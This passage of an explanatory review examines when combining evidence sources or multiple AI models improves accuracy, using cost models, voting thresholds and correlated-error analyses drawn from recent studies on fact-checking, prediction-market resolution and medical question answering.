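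The LIAR result shows that adding a source unsuited to the question can reduce accuracy. Models with evidence from PubMed judged 20 percent of the political statements correctly, little better than the 17 percent expected from guessing among six labels. With evidence from Wikipedia, they judged 23 percent correctly. When the system merged sentences from PubMed and Wikipedia with Google's, accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

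The gain on AVeriTeC may come from the amount of evidence rather than the variety of sources. The system selects up to a fixed number of sentences from each source, so the merged prompt can contain three times as much evidence as a single-source prompt. A fairer test would compare the merged prompt with a Google-only prompt that contains three times the usual number of sentences.

The three sources may also overlap, since a Google search can return Wikipedia articles and medical papers. Google's advantage on LIAR may also be due to finding the articles that gave the answers, because LIAR's labels come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the searches had no date limit.

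Biswas and Uzuner also found that the models were generally more confident when the three sources led to the same verdict than when they did not. This difference in confidence does not show that the models were more accurate when the sources agreed.

### Different models with the same documents

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) did the opposite, varying the models while keeping the evidence the same. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone must later decide whether it did. The study gave this task to three models on 1,189 questions from the US exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and one from OpenAI, which the paper calls GPT-5 nano in some places and GPT-4o in others.

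For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, and all three models received the same set. The experiment therefore tests whether the models interpret the same evidence differently, not whether separate searches help.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |

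The majority vote got six more questions right than DeepSeek-V3, and the weighted vote got 12 more. Both required running three models instead of one. Kota describes the improvement over the best model as statistically significant, but the significance tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with a version that includes discussion.

Three independent models with this accuracy would have reached about 91 percent in a majority vote. The correlations between these models' errors were 0.53 to 0.69, higher than the average Kohli found between judges on an ordinary benchmark. When all three models agreed, they were right 88 percent of the time and wrong on 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99 percent of the time when they agreed.

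Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before voting. Accuracy in this version was only 76 percent, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. But the revisions can't explain most of the drop, because models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of only two. Undoing these changes shows that each model was already right on only about 75 or 76 percent of questions before the discussion, compared with 81 to 82 percent in the version without discussion.

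Some of the unanimous errors resemble the coal example. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. Several of the ten sources returned by the search listed hosts, but none mentioned him. All three models answered no, but he did host. Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would rise above a certain level during a given period. It did, but the sources contained only earlier forecasts, and all three models again answered no.

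A fourth model given the same ten sources would probably have made the same mistakes. A different search might have found a later report about Powell, and a database of share prices would have answered the question about the index directly. Kota recommends specialised sources like this for questions about prices but did not test them.

It is not always clear whether the models need better evidence or better reasoning. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none stated that a bill had become law, so all three models wrongly answered no. Kota classifies this as a shared bias in interpreting the evidence, but no was a reasonable answer given those sources. A search for the bill's legislative record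 could have shown that it had become law.

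## Costs, withheld answers and when a second route is worth paying for

A search for the bill's record would have cost little on that question, but a developer can't know in advance which questions need a second source. Consulting one every time adds cost even when the first answer was right. Requiring the sources to agree also withholds some correct answers, and if the system takes a vote instead, less reliable routes can outvote a more reliable one.

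### Computation and delay

Suppose each route costs one cent and takes ten seconds, and one question in five needs a second route. Running both routes at once costs two cents per question and takes ten seconds. Running the second only when needed costs 1.2 cents on average, but one user in five waits twenty seconds.

Token counts don't measure delay. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares token use and running time across tasks in a benchmark for industrial maintenance. Tasks that passed through several agents used about a quarter fewer tokens than single-agent tasks in the "IoT" category, but took 51 percent longer. The tasks themselves differed, so these figures don't show how adding agents to a given task would change its token use or running time.

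*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single- and multi-agent configurations of GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. The configurations called the model different numbers of times, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more agents from that of more computation.

Comparisons at equal budgets avoid this problem, but their results can depend on which budget is used. *AgentBalance* (2025) describes a method that first chooses which models the agents run on and then how they communicate. At the smallest token budget, the method scored 71.9 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, while two other multi-agent designs scored 61.8 and 61.5 percent. At the largest budget, it led a third design by only 1.3 points.

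### When requiring agreement pays

Suppose a yes-or-no question has two routes, each right with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The first route alone gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − p. If the system requires agreement, it gives a wrong answer only when both routes are wrong, so by the two-route calculation given earlier, the requirement avoids

(1 − p) − [(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

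errors per question. It withholds twice as many answers, because the first route is right in half of the disagreements.

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, D the cost of a withheld one and c the price of the second route, with a right answer costing nothing. The requirement pays when

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)(L − 2D) > c

When two equally accurate routes disagree, picking one of their answers costs L/2 on average, where L is the cost of a wrong answer. Withholding the answer costs D, so it makes sense only if D is less than L/2. If D is more than L/2, requiring the routes to agree before answering loses money even when the second route is free.

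The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Each route is right 80 percent of the time, a wrong answer costs $100, and a withheld one costs $30, perhaps because a person has to look it up.

| ρ | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Answers withheld per 100 questions | Highest price worth paying for the second route, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | $6.40 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 22.4 | $4.48 |
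| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | $3.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | $0.64 |

A second route is worth less when the routes are more accurate. If both were right 95 percent of the time, the second would be worth at most $0.95 at ρ = 0.5.

The rule compares the requirement only with answering every question from the first route. A developer should also consider passing every question to a person. If that cost $10 per question instead of $30, it would be cheaper than using the first route alone, whose errors cost $20 per question on average. It would also be cheaper than requiring agreement at ρ = 0.5, which would cost $13.60 per question before paying for the second route. With an independent second route, the requirement would cost $7.20 per question, so paying up to $2.80 per question for that route would be worthwhile.

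Suppose the system uses an extra step to resolve disagreements instead of withholding answers. If the step costs r and gives the right answer to a disputed question with probability q, a disagreement costs r + (1 − q)L, which replaces D in the rule. If the step costs $10 and is right 90 percent of the time, a disagreement costs $20 instead of $30, and at ρ = 0.5 the second route is worth up to $4.80. The developer has to measure q on disputed questions, since these may be harder than average.

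A third route can serve as this extra step. This gives the same result as a majority vote among three routes, because the third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. At ρ = 0.5, only 16 percent of questions would need the third route. Following the first route after every disagreement would make the second route useless, since the system would always return the first route's answer.

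### Questions with one route, and votes with weak ones

A strict requirement for a second route withholds every answer that only one route can supply. Suppose 30 of every 100 questions in the example have only one route. With 80 percent accuracy, 24 of those 30 answers would have been right. Withholding them all costs $900, while giving them would cost $600 in errors, so the strict rule loses $300 on these questions. At ρ = 0.5, it gains at most $224 on the other 70, which is too little to offset the loss.

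The developer would do better to answer the 30 questions that have only one route and mark those answers as unconfirmed. The chance that the first route's answer is wrong rises from 20 to 50 percent when a second route disagrees with it, but stays at 20 percent when there is no second route. This assumes that single-route answers are as accurate as the rest, which may not be true for obscure subjects.

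Voting avoids withholding answers but can be less accurate than using the best route alone. Suppose one route is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 70 percent of the time. Even if all three are independent, a majority vote is right only 86.8 percent of the time. If the two weaker routes' errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy falls to 78.4 percent, because those routes more often make the same mistake and outvote the strong one.

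Weighting the votes by accuracy prevents this. On the log-odds scale, the strong route has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never overrule it. They can still lower confidence in its answer, which is useful only if the system can then abstain or look further.

### Voting thresholds when one kind of error costs more

A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" often have different costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied systems that accept a claim, solution or program if at least k of n agents approve it. They calculate the loss from each threshold as

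share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items accepted

where κ is the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by how many times more costly it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. If accepting a false claim costs nine times as much but only one claim in ten is false, κ is 1.

For example, suppose five independent agents each approve 80 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones.

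| Approvals required | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best at κ = 1, and four approvals are best at κ = 4. The best rule changes at a κ of about 2.3.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated the models' accuracies and error correlations from half the items, used these estimates to choose thresholds for five values of κ, and measured the loss on the other half.

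| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

About 82 percent of the improvement came from taking the costs of the two errors into account, so a developer who knows those costs can get most of the benefit without measuring dependence. Accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases, but usually had little effect on the loss. These results apply to fixed groups of models on four benchmarks, and a developer would need labelled examples to set thresholds for another task.

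Paying for repeated answers from one model barely helped. A majority vote among three samples lowered the loss by 0.001 on average, before the loss is multiplied by 100.

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. Suppose five agents each independently approve 80 percent of true claims. All five approve the 20 percent of false claims that match a belief they share, and each independently approves 10 percent of the other false claims.

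All five agents then approve 33 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Exactly four approve 41 percent of true claims but only 0.04 percent of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, a claim with five approvals has a 62 percent chance of being true, while a claim with four has a 99.9 percent chance because the single rejection rules out the shared belief.

### Buying a second route only when needed

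A developer can apply the cost rule to each question separately and buy a second route only when the stakes or the doubt are high enough. Suppose a second route costs $1, ρ is 0.5, and withholding an answer costs 30 percent as much as getting it wrong. If the first route has an 80 percent chance of being right, a second route is worth buying when an error costs more than about $31. If the chance is 95 percent, that threshold rises to about $105.

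Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, tested an early design of this kind on six sets of reasoning problems. GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model, answered each problem several times, sometimes by reasoning in words and sometimes by writing code. In one version, the system accepted GPT-3.5-turbo's answer if the two methods' most common answers matched. Otherwise it passed the problem to GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much per token of output.

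The expected cost is the cost of the cheap stage plus the cost of the strong model times the share of problems passed to it. If the cheap stage costs 10 percent as much as the strong model and passes on 30 percent of the problems, the total is 40 percent of the strong model's cost. Versions that combined words and code reached about 92.9 percent accuracy at 40 percent of GPT-4's cost, compared with 93.1 percent for GPT-4. The GPT-4 baseline used a vote among three answers, so the saving against a single GPT-4 answer would be smaller.

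Agreement between the answers reached in words and in code served here mainly as a sign that a problem was easy. As with MathPrompter, a shared misreading of the problem could still produce matching wrong answers, and the system would then not call GPT-4.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, work out when a system should stop buying answers to a yes-or-no question. The system updates the log-odds after each answer and stops once the probability of either answer passes a target. They prove that when the target is very high, a system needs at most two models to keep its cost close to that of the best possible policy. It uses one while the evidence favours "yes" and the other while the evidence favours "no".

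Each of the two models is the one that can confirm its answer at the lowest combined price and delay. For example, suppose a model answers "no" to 5 percent of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and to 60 percent of those whose true answer is "no". Its "no" multiplies the odds of "no" by 12 (0.60/0.05), but its "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.40), so it is better suited to confirming a "no".

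Deciding after each answer whether to query again also costs less than fixing the number of queries beforehand. Li and colleagues found that the best fixed plan costs four times as much in a limiting case where each answer carries very little information.

Their model assumes, however, that answers are independent given the truth, even when the same AI model answers repeatedly. Suppose an AI model is right 80 percent of the time, "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and the system stops once the calculated probability reaches 99 percent. Four matching answers would raise it to 99.6 percent. But if the AI model is only repeating itself, the true probability is still 80 percent. The system therefore needs to discount each further answer for its correlation with earlier ones, or it will stop too soon.

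A developer could also let a model decide when to pay for a check, but many models do this poorly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models 74 simulated tasks in which they could pay to test one of two partners before relying on them. In 32 of the tasks, the best choice was not to test, but the models bought 108 tests in these tasks, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs. In one task, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered the expected cost of later mistakes by only 0.046.

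Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 tasks where testing was best. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception and made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the benchmark's 324 scenarios.

Giving the models exact probabilities for their partners' reliability did not solve the problem. In a separate group of scenarios, it corrected six of Haiku's eight errors but caused five new ones. When a developer can estimate the costs and probabilities, it is safer to have ordinary software compare the benefit of a check with its cost.

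### Challenging a unanimous answer

A system that looks for more evidence only when its agents disagree will never check a unanimous mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens in a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from one model and searches for evidence if they differ. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched for 746 questions (59 percent), and the shared answer was wrong for 100 of those (13.4 percent). On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79 percent of unanimous answers were wrong.

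The researchers added a step that challenges unanimous answers. The model writes search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times with access to those documents, with instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. The new queries were about infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

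This step overturned 14 percent of the wrong unanimous answers on MedQA and 4.2 percent of the right ones. The instruction alone overturned none, and unrelated documents overturned only 1 percent of the wrong answers, so the content of the retrieved evidence mattered.

However, a changed majority is a weak signal for withholding an answer. The majority changed for 14 percent of wrong answers and 4.2 percent of right ones, but right answers were much more common, so these percentages amount to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Withholding all 41 would reduce the error rate among the rest only from 13.4 to 12.2 percent. The step also takes a median of 114 seconds and 4,381 tokens per question, on top of the 72 seconds needed to answer.

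Wang and colleagues therefore used a graded score. It combines the share of the eight new answers that kept the original choice with a measure of how well the original explanations supported one another. They then used questions with known answers to set a cut-off. For each candidate cut-off, they tested statistically whether the error rate among the answered questions was below a chosen limit. The system uses the passing cut-off that lets it answer the most questions. The limit holds with 95 percent confidence if new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off.

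With a limit of 15 percent, the system answered 55.3 percent of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0 percent of those answers were wrong. It withheld about 45 of every 100 unanimous answers, about 36 of them right and 8 wrong. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a withheld one, even before counting the cost of the check. That may be true in medicine but not in many other uses.

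Part of this loss came from a shortage of labelled questions. The error rate was already below the limit before the system withheld any answers, but the test had too little data to confirm this. With more labelled questions, the system could answer 89 percent of the unanimous questions under the same limit.

The guarantee also limits only the average error rate across all questions, so the rate in a single specialty can exceed the 15 percent limit. In emergency medicine, 19.1 percent of the system's answers were wrong. The researchers tested only models with about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so stronger models and open-ended questions may give different results.

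### A better model or a check of the reasoning

The money for a second route might buy more accuracy if spent on a better model. In the dollar example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time instead of 80 would save $10 per question without withholding any answers. A second route saves $3.20 at ρ = 0.5 and $6.40 if it is fully independent. In the maths competition described earlier, a larger model also helped far more than different prompts.

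Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or outperformed multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. They argue that passing messages between agents can lose information but, by the data-processing inequality, cannot add any. They expect multi-agent systems to catch up when a single agent uses its context poorly or when more computation is available.

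Checking the agents' reasoning is another option. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* reports that comparing the agents' arguments at the points where they diverge raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points over majority voting. This comparison, the final step, used 973 tokens per question on average. A judge that read every argument in full used 1,762, and a model that solved the problem again used 2,046.

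On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the method found the right answer 65 percent of the time. It also rejected about 3 percent of correct majorities. At these rates, it improves on majority voting only if there is at least one such wrong majority for every 24 correct ones. Such cases become rarer as models improve. The gain over majority voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model.

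Neither option helps when the evidence itself is wrong. In the coal example, even a perfect model could not correct for the faulty scale. The paper on reasoning trees acknowledges that its method can do little if all agents follow the same faulty reasoning or if none of them finds the right answer. Tran and Kiela's argument applies to agents that have the same information, whereas a second evidence root can add new information.

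A developer can choose between these options by tracing errors on questions with known answers. Suppose a system makes 20 errors per 100 questions, 15 from faulty sources and 5 from misreading or miscalculation. A better model that halves the misreading and miscalculation errors would remove 2.5 errors. Requiring agreement with a fully independent, equally accurate route would remove 16 errors but also withhold 32 answers.
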